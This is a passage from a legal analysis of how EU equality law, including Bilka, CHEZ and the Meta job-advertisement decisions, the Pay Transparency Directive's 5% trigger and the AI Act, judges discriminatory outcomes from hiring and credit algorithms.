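The consistency requirement has been more useful to claimants. A measure is appropriate only if the defendant pursues its aim consistently and systematically. In *Leone* (2014), France gave civil servants extra pension credit for each child if they had taken at least two months' leave, which nearly all mothers and few fathers had done. The government said it was compensating parents for harm to their careers. The Court doubted this, partly because the leave already counted towards the pension.

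The French Council of State upheld the rule in 2015 anyway. It reasoned that women with children advance more slowly in their careers than men and have lower pensions as a result. National courts make the final assessment, so the Court's doubts about a justification do not always decide the case. The Court can also give the defendant considerable room to justify a rule from the start. In *Kleinsteuber*, a Mars employee who had worked both full-time and part-time challenged the formula for her company pension. According to the case report *Part-time work and sex discrimination* (2017), such a formula can be acceptable if it has legitimate objectives.

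### Whether a larger disparity needs a stronger justification

The Court of Justice has not required an employer that rejects women at three times the rate of men to have a better reason than one that rejects them slightly more often. In *Bilka*, it said that if a measure passes the justification test, affecting "a far greater number of women than men" does not make it unlawful. In *Steinicke*, the Court used the figure of 90% to help establish the disadvantage, but did not return to it when it discussed the justification.

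In *CHEZ*, the Court came closest to requiring stronger justification for larger disparities. The Bulgarian court had to decide whether any other measure would be as effective as placing the meters out of reach and, if not, whether the disadvantages were out of proportion to the company's aims. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-83/14*, the formal ruling contains the same requirement. But the Court described disadvantages that concern how badly the practice treated each resident: residents could not check their electricity consumption, and the practice was offensive and stigmatising. It did not say that the justification had to be stronger because the practice affected more Roma people or a larger proportion of them. It took a similar approach to the loss of a home in the Slagelse case. Tobler notes that the Court rarely reaches this final weighing.

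How strictly courts assess a justification can also depend on the protected ground. In *CHEZ*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that courts must interpret objective justification strictly where a difference in treatment concerns racial or ethnic origin. A lender whose model disadvantages Roma applicants may therefore need a stronger defence than one whose model disadvantages women to the same extent.

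Under *Enderby*, an employer has to justify the whole of a pay gap, but a larger gap does not require a better reason. If a shortage of pharmacists explains why a health service pays them more than speech therapists, the difference in pay has to be proportionate to the shortage. Enderby earned £4,000 less than the pharmacist. If the shortage accounted for £2,500 of that, the employer would have to justify the remaining £1,500 in another way.

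Lord Nicholls, a British judge, gave the clearest statement of a sliding scale in *Barry v Midland Bank* (1999), a dispute about severance pay. He said that the more serious the disparate impact, the more cogent the justification must be. In *Seymour-Smith*, he took a similar view of a government's duty to monitor its rules. Advocate General Kokott's opinion in *YS* also points towards a flexible standard, although she based it on men's economic position rather than the size of the gap.

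Whether a sliding scale makes sense depends on what a justification does. Mulder describes two readings, and the Court has not clearly chosen between them. On the first reading, the defendant admits that its rule harms women and offers an interest that outweighs the harm, so it is natural to require a weightier interest when the harm is greater. On the second, the defendant shows that something other than sex caused the disadvantage, so there was no discrimination, and a judge only has to ask whether the explanation is true. Mulder doubts that the choice has made much practical difference but warns that judges who look only for a cause may pay little attention to the harm.

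In the headscarf cases, Samira Achbita's employer banned all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work, whereas Asma Bougnaoui's employer asked her to remove her headscarf only when she met certain customers. The Court treated the narrower rule as direct discrimination and refused to let customers' wishes justify it, but accepted that the broader rule could be justified. In *The Protected Grounds of Religion and Belief*, van den Brink (2023) agrees that the broader rule was indirect discrimination but thinks the Court demanded too little justification for it, since it did more harm than the narrower one. In *The Impact of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights on Anti-Discrimination Law*, Ward (2018) similarly criticises *Glatzel*, in which the Court upheld eyesight standards for lorry drivers for reasons of road safety without asking how onerous it was for Glatzel to be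 unable to drive heavy vehicles for a living.

How much justification a rule needs depends less on the total size of the disparity than on how much of it the defendant could have avoided, and what it would have had to give up to do so. An essential job qualification may produce a ratio of 0.40, while a ratio of 0.85 may come entirely from an unnecessary question.

### Accuracy as an aim or a means

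None of these judgments concerned a predictive model. An employer defending such a model would probably start with its accuracy, the share of its decisions that match some record of the right answer, such as later performance ratings.

Under *Bilka*, accuracy looks more like a means than an aim, because an employer needs capable staff and a lender needs borrowers who repay. If accuracy were the aim, the most accurate model would always be necessary, because any other model would achieve the aim less well. The test would then have no effect. In *WABE*, the Court similarly took the employer's neutrality as the aim and reasoned that the employer could achieve it only by banning every visible sign, however small. How a defendant describes its aim can therefore largely determine whether its rule passes the test.

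The employer cannot observe how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so accuracy on past data may be its only evidence that the model works. That is a good reason to measure accuracy, but it does not establish that the employer has a real need for each additional percentage point of accuracy. In *WABE*, the Court at least required proof that the employer would suffer if it gave up its policy.

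### Two models

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that can interview 800 people. The employer's past records suggest that 800 of the applicants are suitable. The employer can choose between model A, which is 82% accurate and has a selection-rate ratio of 0.70, and model B, which is 81% accurate and has a ratio of 0.88.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men interviewed | 471 | 426 |
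| Women interviewed | 329 | 374 |
| Women's selection rate ÷ men's | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Correct decisions out of 2,000 | 1,640 | 1,620 |
| Suitable people interviewed | 620 | 610 |
| Suitable people rejected | 180 | 190 |

With model B, 45 more women and 45 fewer men get an interview, and the employer sees ten fewer suitable people.

The employer's lawyer would rely on the wording of *CHEZ*, in which the Court referred to other measures "as effective" as the one under challenge. Model B is slightly less effective, so on a literal reading it is not an alternative. In *Achbita*, the Court also said that an employer had to look for another post for its employee only if this did not impose an additional burden on the employer. For a lender with a million applications, losing one percentage point of accuracy would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions. Adopting model B would not end the dispute, because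 it still selects 52 fewer women than men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. A claimant could then propose a model C with 80% accuracy and a ratio of 0.95, and the Court has never said how much accuracy an employer must give up for a given reduction in the gap.

The claimant's lawyer would argue that the employer's aim is to hire capable people, and that both models achieve it. The employer could find the ten missing candidates by interviewing a few more people from model B's ranking. If half of the next candidates were suitable, 20 more interviews would be enough. The employer's objection would then be the cost of those interviews, and under *Steinicke* an employer cannot rely on increased cost alone.

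The accuracy figures may also be wrong. Suppose managers underrated women in the past, so the records wrongly label as unsuitable ten of the women whom model B selects and model A rejects. Correcting those labels would take ten correct decisions away from model A and give ten to model B, so both would have 1,630. If the managers had underrated more than ten of these women, model B would be the more accurate one. The difference could also be due to chance. If the models disagreed about 200 applicants and were really equally accurate, one would still beat the other by 20 or more correct decisions about 18% of the time.

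On these figures, the claimant has the better argument. The employer has to prove that model A is necessary, and it cannot do so if the model's advantage may come from flawed records or chance, or is worth only a few interviews. The employer's position would be much stronger if model B were 72% accurate, or if a wrong decision endangered someone, as it might in pilot selection. But if a court read "as effective" literally, model A would pass the necessity test whenever its advantage was real. The claimant would then have to rely on the final weighing of harm against aims, which the Court rarely carries out.

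### Who has to look for model B

The defendant must prove that its measure was justified, which includes proving that it was necessary. In *Steinicke*, the Court required the employer to establish its justification before the German judges. In *Achbita*, it told the employer to check whether it could offer the employee a post without customer contact before dismissing her. Mulder describes a similar decision by a Danish appeal court in 2020. A company had made a single mother redundant because it assumed that she could not be flexible, and the court stressed that the company had never asked her.

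Under Title VII, by contrast, the claimant has to show that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. A rejected applicant would struggle to do this with software, because she would need the employer's data to train and test another model. The EU rule suits software better. It also discourages deliberate ignorance, because an employer that never compared its model with others would have no evidence that they were worse.

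No employer can try every possible model, so a court would have to decide how much searching is enough. Developers usually train several versions before they choose one, and it would be reasonable to expect them to record the selection rates and accuracy of each. An employer that bought its software would have to ask the vendor for these records or test other products. The claimant could help her case by pointing to publicly known alternatives. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian judges mentioned media reports of other feasible ways to protect the meters.

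To choose between models A and B, a court would need both models' results on the same applicants, including how many men and women each selected and how many decisions differed. It would also need to know who created the records behind the 82% accuracy figure, whether each model is equally accurate for men and women, and how much a wrong decision would harm this employer. If the employer lets managers interview anyone regardless of score, or uses a 75% accurate model for similar jobs, its conduct is inconsistent with its claim that it needs 82% accuracy.

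The court would also have to examine how model B reduces the gap. If the model ignores breaks in employment, the employer can apply it to everyone in the same way. If it sets a lower pass mark for women, it could exceed the limits on positive action, in which case it would not be a lawful alternative.

An employer also cannot use a model that did not yet exist, but a later change can count against it. Germany opened its scheme to part-timers in 2000, while Steinicke's case was under way, and the Court took this as a sign that the expected costs were less serious than her employer claimed. A company that replaced model A with model B a year after rejecting an applicant could face the same inference. This might make some companies reluctant to improve their software while a claim is pending, although keeping model A would expose them to further claims.

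## How courts and equality bodies have judged algorithms

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on an algorithm under the equality directives. Lütz's slides from April 2026, *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*, list seven of the Court's judgments that bear on algorithmic discrimination. *Meister*, *Schuch-Ghannadan*, *CHEZ* and *Kaltoft* applied equality law to decisions that people had made. *Ligue des droits humains*, *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* involved automated systems, but the Court decided them under data protection law or a directive on airline passenger records. Lütz also mentions C-806/24, a Bulgarian reference about automated telephone billing and the right to an explanation under the EU's AI Act. The slides name no pending reference about an algorithm under the equality directives, although a national court could have made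 one since.

Such references are rare partly because equality bodies have handled many of the disputes. In *Belov* (2013), the Court declined to answer questions from Bulgaria's equality commission because it did not regard the commission's procedure as judicial.

The Court came closest in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), about software that compares airline passengers with predetermined criteria to select people for checks. It held that the criteria must not rely on characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion. Even neutral criteria must not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage, and staff must review every match individually. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five in six matches were found wrong on review. It had no breakdown of these errors by group, and it did not say how much error rates could differ between groups.

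National courts and equality bodies have gone further, but none of the decisions below applied a numerical threshold.

| Case | What the system did | Evidence on outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi (Finland, 2018) | Scored credit applicants | The points given for sex, language, age and place of residence | Direct discrimination |
| SyRI (Netherlands, 2020) | Flagged people for welfare fraud investigations | None; the model was secret | Breach of the right to private life |
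| Deliveroo (Italy, 2020) | Ranked riders for access to shifts | None; the court relied on how the ranking worked | Indirect discrimination |
| GALOP II (Netherlands) | Selected addresses for welfare checks | None; nobody could explain the selection | Home visits unlawful |
| Breeze (Netherlands, 2023) | Selected dating profiles to show | None by ethnic origin | Company had to prevent the disadvantage |
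| Exam software (Netherlands, 2023) | Detected students' faces | Login records | University rebutted the presumption |
| Facebook job advertisements (Netherlands, 2025) | Chose who saw each advertisement | Men's and women's shares of viewers | Indirect discrimination |
| Facebook job advertisements (France, 2025) | Chose who saw each advertisement | Test advertisements | Indirect discrimination |

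### Rules that a judge could read

Svea Ekonomi, a financial company, refused a Finnish man credit for an online purchase without examining his finances. It based his score on general statistics, giving men fewer points than women and native Finnish speakers fewer than native Swedish speakers. Age and living in a remote rural area also affected the score. Finland's Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal held that this was direct discrimination on several grounds. It ordered the company to stop and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

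The tribunal did not need to compare approval rates for men and women, because the scoring method took points away from men. Even a small deduction would have treated them less favourably. The case also shows the importance of national law, because sex was the only one of these factors that the EU directives protect in credit.

The rule in the Bologna case appeared neutral. Deliveroo ranked riders by how reliably they attended booked sessions and how often they worked at peak times. Higher-ranked riders could book the week's sessions first, and the others chose from what remained. Riders who cancelled late lost points whatever the reason, so a rider who joined a strike could lose future work.

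The court held in December 2020 that Deliveroo's ranking of riders indirectly discriminated against those who took part in collective action, and awarded €50,000 to the trade unions that had sued. It looked at how the ranking was designed and did not count how many strikers had dropped down the list, an approach much like the Court of Justice's in *O'Flynn*. Deliveroo already disregarded late cancellations caused by an accident at work or a technical fault, so it could have made other exceptions. This made its rule on late cancellations hard to justify, which would have counted against Deliveroo whatever threshold the court had applied.

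### Systems that nobody could examine

SyRI linked data from several Dutch public bodies to identify people to investigate for fraud. The government had used it only in neighbourhoods with many poorer and vulnerable residents. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court saw a risk that the system would make connections based on low income or an immigration background. It could not tell whether safeguards dealt with that risk, because the government had not disclosed the indicators or the model.

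The Dutch Administrative High Court later applied this reasoning to an individual complaint by a social assistance claimant. Officials had visited his home after a risk model in a project called GALOP II selected his address for a check. He suspected that the selection was discriminatory. Since nobody could explain how the model chose addresses, the authorities could not refute his suspicion, and the court held that the visits were unlawful. The ruling goes much further than that of the German court, which awarded Galina Meister nothing for the employer's silence. But GALOP II involved a public authority entering someone's home, which the authority must always be able to justify, so a private employer would argue that its case is different.

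The dating app Breeze brought its own case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body. Breeze shows its users a small selection of profiles, chosen by an algorithm that predicts who will like whom. The company suspected that the algorithm showed users with dark skin or non-Dutch origins less often. According to *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the Institute decided in September 2023 that this suspicion was justified and that Breeze must prevent the discrimination. Breeze did not record its users' ethnic origin, so nobody knew how large the effect was, and the decision gave Breeze no figure to aim for.

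The Institute's decisions do not bind the parties, but more than three quarters of its findings of discrimination led to measures, according to researchers cited in a government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

Another Dutch system led to compensation without a ruling on any threshold. From 2012 to 2023, the agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to select students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents. The profile used a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Students with a migration background were more likely to get high scores, and in March 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. The government later set aside €61 million for repayments.

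The agency had not used data on ethnic origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used records of more than 250,000 students to test a tool that can search for possible disparities without such data. The tool sorts people into clusters by the inputs the algorithm used and looks for clusters with unusually high risk scores. Other data are then needed to check whether a protected group is over-represented in those clusters. The tool picked up the known disparity between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background. The audit's simulations also showed that the tool can give misleading results, so a flagged cluster is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove a disadvantage.

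### Facebook's job advertisements

Outcome figures mattered most in the case against Meta, Facebook's owner. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in several countries to test who would see them. Men made up 90.9% of the viewers for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took these results to the Institute.

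On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the tests raised a presumption of discrimination that Meta did not rebut. Because the algorithm can reinforce stereotypes, Meta has a duty to monitor it for this and counteract it, and Meta had not shown that it did so.

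A strict reader of *Alcampo* and *Voß* could have challenged the figures. They give the proportions of men and women among the people who saw the advertisements, but not how many men and women could have seen them. They also combine several countries, whereas the decision concerned users in the Netherlands. The Institute found that Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women there, as Dotto reported for CNN.

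The objection about missing population figures matters little because the two sets of advertisements were skewed in opposite directions. If both drew on the same pool of users, no single sex ratio in that pool can explain both results.

| Men's share of the pool | Man's chance of seeing a mechanic advertisement ÷ woman's | Woman's chance of seeing a teacher advertisement ÷ man's |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15.0 | 2.4 |
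| 50% | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 8.6 |

A larger share of men in the pool lowers one ratio and raises the other by the same factor, so their product stays at about 37 and at least one of them must be 6 or more. In *KfH*, the Court of Justice treated a ratio of about 1.7 as apparently sufficient.

Global Witness could collect this evidence without Meta's help because Facebook shows advertisers who saw their advertisements. A rejected applicant has no comparable way to test an employer's screening tool.

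France's Defender of Rights also found, on 10 October 2025, that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their sex and that this is indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling.

### The cases in between

The successful claimants could point to a scoring rule that took points from men, a ranking that penalised strikers, a very large disparity, or an opponent that could not explain its own system. None of this helps someone whose evidence is a ratio of 0.85 from a tool with no obviously suspicious input. These cases therefore do not narrow the gap between *Seymour-Smith* and *KfH*.

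A Dutch case about exam software came closest to a dispute over measured outcomes. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that the software had trouble detecting her face. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence for a presumption of discrimination. The university then produced login records, and in October 2023 the Institute concluded that the software had not put her at a disadvantage, although it criticised how the university had handled her complaint. The Institute based this conclusion on her own exams, so it did not have to decide how much worse the software could lawfully perform for Black students in general.

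Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, criticise Germany's draft reform of its equality law for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They describe a Black courier who lost access to his work account because a delivery company's face check did not recognise him. Suppose such a check wrongly locks out 1% of 1,000 Black couriers and 0.2% of 10,000 white couriers, and each person locked out loses their income. Black couriers are five times as likely to be locked out, but the rate at which they keep access is 99% of the rate for white couriers. They are also only a third of the 30 people locked out, so a claim would fail if the test required most of those affected to be Black. A court hearing such a claim would have to choose a measure before it could discuss a threshold.

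Numerical targets can also become necessary after a finding of discrimination, to determine when the defendant has done enough. In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements and agreed to make the audience that saw an advertisement more similar to the audience eligible to see it. By the end of 2023, the shares of men or women in the two audiences had to differ by no more than 10% in 91.7% of advertisements. The Dutch decision sets no such target, so Meta could comply with the duty to monitor and still dispute how much of the skew it must remove.

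The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens in Dutch) does not appear to want a purely numerical answer. Research it published, summarised in *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), found that quantitative fairness methods share elements with the legal test but cannot prove or prevent discrimination on their own.

### Treating a close proxy as direct discrimination

A claimant who can show direct discrimination does not need a threshold. But a model rarely contains a field for sex or ethnic origin, and usually relies on proxies, which are inputs that correlate with such a characteristic. *Discriminación algorítmica* (Capellà Ricart, 2024) draws on Tobler to explain when the Court of Justice treats a formally neutral criterion as direct discrimination. The Court does so if someone chose the criterion for reasons related to the characteristic, as may have been the case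 in *CHEZ*, or if the criterion is inseparable from that characteristic.

Pregnancy is the standard example of an inseparable criterion. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer refused to hire a pregnant woman, and the Court held that she did not need to compare herself with a man. In *Nikoloudi* (2005), a Greek telephone company excluded part-time cleaners from permanent posts. Its staff rules allowed only women to be part-time cleaners, so the exclusion harmed only women.

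The Court extended this approach to rules that exclude an entire protected group, even if they also exclude other people. *Maruko* (2008) concerned a German survivor's pension for spouses. The Advocate General considered the rule indirectly discriminatory because it distinguished between marriage and registered partnership. The Court held that it was directly discriminatory if spouses and registered partners were comparable as regards the pension, because only same-sex couples could register. *Hay* (2013) concerned a French bank that gave staff leave and a bonus when they married. Different-sex couples in civil partnerships also missed these benefits, but the Court again found direct discrimination because same-sex couples could not marry.

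In *Jyske Finans*, the court found that country of birth was not closely enough tied to ethnic origin. But according to Moeschel's summary of the Danish housing judgment, nationality, religion, language and cultural background can all help define ethnicity. A model that combines birthplace, language and religion might therefore be easier to challenge than one that uses a single indicator of origin.

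Some algorithmic proxies would meet even the strictest version of the test. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that, according to press reports in 2018, marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. That criterion harmed only women. Capellà Ricart cites Alba Soriano Arnanz's similar example of a school whose pupils all belong to one ethnic minority. Having attended that school is inseparable from belonging to the group, but if only most of the pupils belong to it, attendance is merely an indication of membership.

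This approach can have the odd result that a tool that excludes more women is easier to defend. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. One tool rejects everyone who has taken maternity leave, which excludes 150 women. Another rejects everyone with a career break of more than six months, which excludes 300 women and 20 men. The first is direct discrimination, and the employer has almost no defence. The second excludes twice as many women, but 6% of the people it excludes are men and most women are unaffected, so it would probably count as indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify.

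### Whether learned proxies should count

In *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, Parviainen (2024) argues that scholars have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. The ban on direct discrimination protects applicants better because employers have far fewer ways to justify breaching it. Parviainen thinks the Court's reasoning on inseparable criteria can cover the proxies in recruitment software if people can detect and understand those proxies. If people cannot, a claimant might still show that the protected characteristic determined the decision.

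Kelly-Lyth (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, cites a 2009 British judgment about a Jewish school's admissions. Lord Mance explained there that a decision can be directly discriminatory either because its ground is inherently racial, however worthy the motive, or because the decision-maker's reason was racial. Software that learns from biased managers might inherit the second kind.

The best argument for the broader view compares an algorithm to a human recruiter. Suppose a recruiter guesses applicants' sex from CVs without names, is right 95% of the time, and rejects everyone he takes to be a woman. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, he rejects 950 women and 50 men. Few people would call this indirect discrimination just because he also rejected 50 men. A model that infers sex from hundreds of inputs and marks down the applicants it classifies as women could produce the same rejections.

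The analogy holds only if the model is responding to sex. Unlike a recruiter, a model has no beliefs about the applicant, only weights, and a weight may reflect something relevant to the job that happens to be more common among men. One way to find out is to check whether the input predicts job performance within each sex. If having played a certain sport predicts better performance among men and also among women, it carries some information beyond the applicant's sex. If it predicts nothing within either group, the model probably uses it because it reveals sex. But this test requires data on sex and job performance, which the claimant will not have.

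The facts of a case may also fail to settle whether discrimination is direct or indirect. The Finnish tribunal found direct discrimination when it could see the points for sex in Svea Ekonomi's score. The Dutch Institute, which did not have a comparable view of how Meta's algorithm worked, found indirect discrimination, even though Meta acknowledged that data on users' sex could be part of the algorithm.

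Extending the concept of direct discrimination also carries risks. If it covered criteria closely tied to sex, an employer could justify a useful and necessary criterion of this kind only as a genuine occupational requirement. The prohibition also protects members of majority groups, so if any use of sex in a model is direct discrimination, a developer who uses sex to correct a model's bias may risk liability too.

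The approach would still need a threshold if the Court went beyond inseparable criteria, because somebody would have to decide how much overlap is enough. Large language models make this harder to measure because, as Parviainen notes, they can give different answers to the same input. Parviainen considers testing them highly complicated and perhaps impossible. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers can submit each CV many times with different names and compare the averages. They would still need to know how large a difference is meaningful.

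Capellà Ricart would abandon the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination for algorithms. She proposes setting standards of precision for each affected group, including combined groups such as women from an ethnic minority, and starting the legal assessment by checking whether a system meets them. This would cover people whom *Parris* leaves unprotected, but someone would have to set the standards, which is the same problem as setting a threshold for unequal outcomes.

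### What *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives a claimant

To identify a proxy, a claimant has to know which inputs mattered. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet Austria must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data.

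The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

Such an explanation can turn an opaque score into a rule that a judge can assess. Suppose an employer tells a rejected woman that the software would have selected her if her career break had lasted three months instead of fourteen. She can now challenge the rule about career breaks. If the break was maternity leave, she may be able to argue direct discrimination. Otherwise, she can use national statistics about career breaks to argue indirect discrimination, as *Schuch-Ghannadan* allows where specific figures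 are hard to obtain.

The explanation still does not give the applicant selection rates, and it may be incomplete in a way she cannot detect. Several changes might each have reversed the decision, so an employer could truthfully mention only "two more years of experience" and leave out the career break.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by having someone else take the final decision. But in a case against the Dutch bank Bunq, the District Court of The Hague rejected a customer's request for information because employees had taken part in the steps that followed an automated alert. Employers that have a recruiter review each recommendation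 may make the same argument.

French law on university admissions has a similar limit. A student union asked universities for the algorithms they used to rank applicants. The Council of State held that only candidates could obtain such information, and only after the decision and about the criteria used for their own applications. A union or equality body that wanted to detect a pattern would therefore have to collect explanations from many rejected applicants. These could reveal that career breaks come up repeatedly, but calculating a selection rate also requires information about accepted applicants, who have little reason to ask for an explanation.

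## Numbers set by legislators and standards bodies

A threshold could also come from legislators or from the committees that write technical standards. EU legislators have put a percentage into one equality law, which covers pay. Their law on AI contains duties about bias but no percentage.

### The 5% trigger for pay gaps

The Pay Transparency Directive, Directive 2023/970 (European Parliament and Council, 2023), requires employers with at least 100 workers to report their gender pay gap, which is the difference between men's and women's average pay as a percentage of men's. Employers must calculate it for the whole organisation and for each "category of workers", meaning people who do the same work or work of equal value. Employers with 250 or more workers must report every year from June 2027. Those with 150 to 249 must report every three years from the same date, and those with 100 to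 149 must start in June 2031. The European Parliament (2023) describes the directive's requirements as minimum ones, and member states may make smaller employers report too.

Under Article 10 of the EU Pay Transparency Directive, an employer must carry out a "joint pay assessment" with its workers' representatives if its report shows a pay gap of at least 5% between women and men in any category of workers, it has not justified the gap by objective, gender-neutral criteria, and it has not remedied the gap within six months of reporting. The Commission proposed the 5% threshold, while the European Parliament wanted 2.5%.

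The table shows what would happen in a category where men earn €40,000 on average.

| Women's average pay | Gap | What the employer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €38,400 | 4% | Nothing | No joint assessment, but the employer must still remedy any part it cannot justify |
| €37,600 | 6% | Shows that the gap reflects relevant experience | No joint assessment |
| €37,600 | 6% | Removes the gap within six months | No joint assessment |
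| €37,600 | 6% | Neither explains nor removes the gap | Joint assessment |

In the assessment, the employer and the workers' representatives identify the reasons for the gap. They also check whether people who returned from parental leave received the pay rises given while they were away. The employer must show the assessment to its workers and send it to a public monitoring body, and must then remove unjustified differences within a reasonable time.

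A gap of 5% does not establish discrimination, and discrimination can exist where the gap is smaller. The legislators included the 5% figure in the directive but kept the usual definition of indirect discrimination, including the words "particular disadvantage", without adding a number to it.

The 5% gap does not shift the burden of proof either. The burden shifts if the employer breaches its transparency duties, for example by refusing to give a worker pay information, unless the breach was clearly unintentional and minor. The directive cites *Danfoss* for this rule but goes further than the judgment, because it shifts the burden even if the worker has not shown a prima facie case. The union in *Danfoss* had figures showing a gap of 6.4% by the directive's measure.

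For pay, the directive also fills the gap left by *Parris* by defining discrimination to include a combination of sex and another protected ground. But employers need not collect data on any protected ground except sex. A Roma woman can bring a combined claim, but her employer's report will not show whether Roma women are paid 5% less than any other group.

### How the trigger depends on job categories

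Suppose 80 men and 20 women work as engineers for €50,000 each, and 20 men and 80 women work as administrators for €30,000 each. The pay gap across the company is 26%, but there is no gap within either category, so the trigger does not apply. If the two jobs were of equal value, they would belong in one category and the 26% gap would count.

The Berkeley admissions figures changed in a similar way when researchers compared men and women within departments. For pay, however, legislators have limited which factors can be used to group people for comparison. Employers must compare the value of jobs by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, using criteria agreed with workers' representatives where there are any. An employer could still try to hide a gap by splitting a category, and the workers' representatives would have to notice.

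### Slow transposition

The European Parliament and Council's *Directiva 2023/970/UE* (2023, Spanish edition) gave member states until 7 June 2026 to put it into national law. According to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026), only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so by 18 September. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had partly done so, 13 states were working on drafts, and Germany and five others had published nothing. The Commission had not begun infringement proceedings by then.

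Spain's royal decree-law took effect on 19 November 2026, though Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described the country as still days away from finishing transposition. Where a state has not transposed the directive, workers generally cannot enforce the 5% trigger against a private employer. The first compulsory reports are due in June 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how often a 5% gap leads to discrimination being discovered.

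### A number that starts an inquiry

The EU's pay trigger has milder consequences than the American four-fifths rule. An employer whose gap reaches 5% only has to explain it, fix it or examine it with its staff, so the threshold can be strict and crude. Article 10 sets no minimum category size and requires no test of statistical significance. If pay varies with a standard deviation of 10% around the same average for both sexes, a category with four men and four women will show a gap of at least 5% about half the time by chance. With 100 of each, the probability is less than one in a thousand.

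This design answers some of the objections to a fixed threshold. A manager who holds the gap at 4.9% avoids the joint assessment but still has to justify the gap, and a court can still consider gaps below the threshold. Employers must also give the figures for each category to all their workers, which provides the evidence that claimants in *Kelly* and *Meister* lacked.

Legislators could adapt the design to algorithms, but they could not copy the percentage. Suppose screening software is equally likely to select men and women, and selects 30% of applicants on average. With 1,000 men and 500 women, their selection rates would still differ by chance by at least 5% of the men's rate (1.5 percentage points) in more than half of recruitment rounds. A trigger for software would need a wider margin or a longer period of measurement. Rejected applicants also have no representatives inside the company,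 so someone else would have to take on the role of the workers' representatives. An equality body could do this if it had the staff.

The procedure for passing such a law depends on the protected ground. The Pay Transparency Directive rests on the Treaty's equal pay article, which lets the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments legislate together. Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78 rest on a different power, which requires every government to agree, so adding a ratio to their definition of indirect discrimination would be much harder. Legislators could instead put a threshold that triggers an inquiry into AI law, which they passed under their power to regulate the internal market.

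### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies directly in every member state. It imposes most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, and fewer on deployers, the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include those listed in Annex III, such as AI used in employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

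Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act does not specify how to measure bias or how much is too much. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that this leaves the choice of metric to providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, the interpretation of non-discrimination law. Developers therefore still have to consult the equality directives to find out which disparities are unlawful.

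Article 10 also concerns data, but unequal outcomes can arise from how a tool is used. Suppose women's scores from a tool average a fifth of a standard deviation below men's, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. If an employer sets the pass mark so that half the men pass, the women's selection rate is 0.84 of the men's. If only the top 10% of men pass, it is 0.69. The model and its data are the same in both cases, so a vendor could not guarantee any particular ratio without controlling how its customers use the scores.

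Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that this duty does not specify what the monitoring should look like. The original Act let the Commission prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. Legislators removed that power in 2026 and asked for guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This change moved away from the common reporting format that supporters of a standard measure want.

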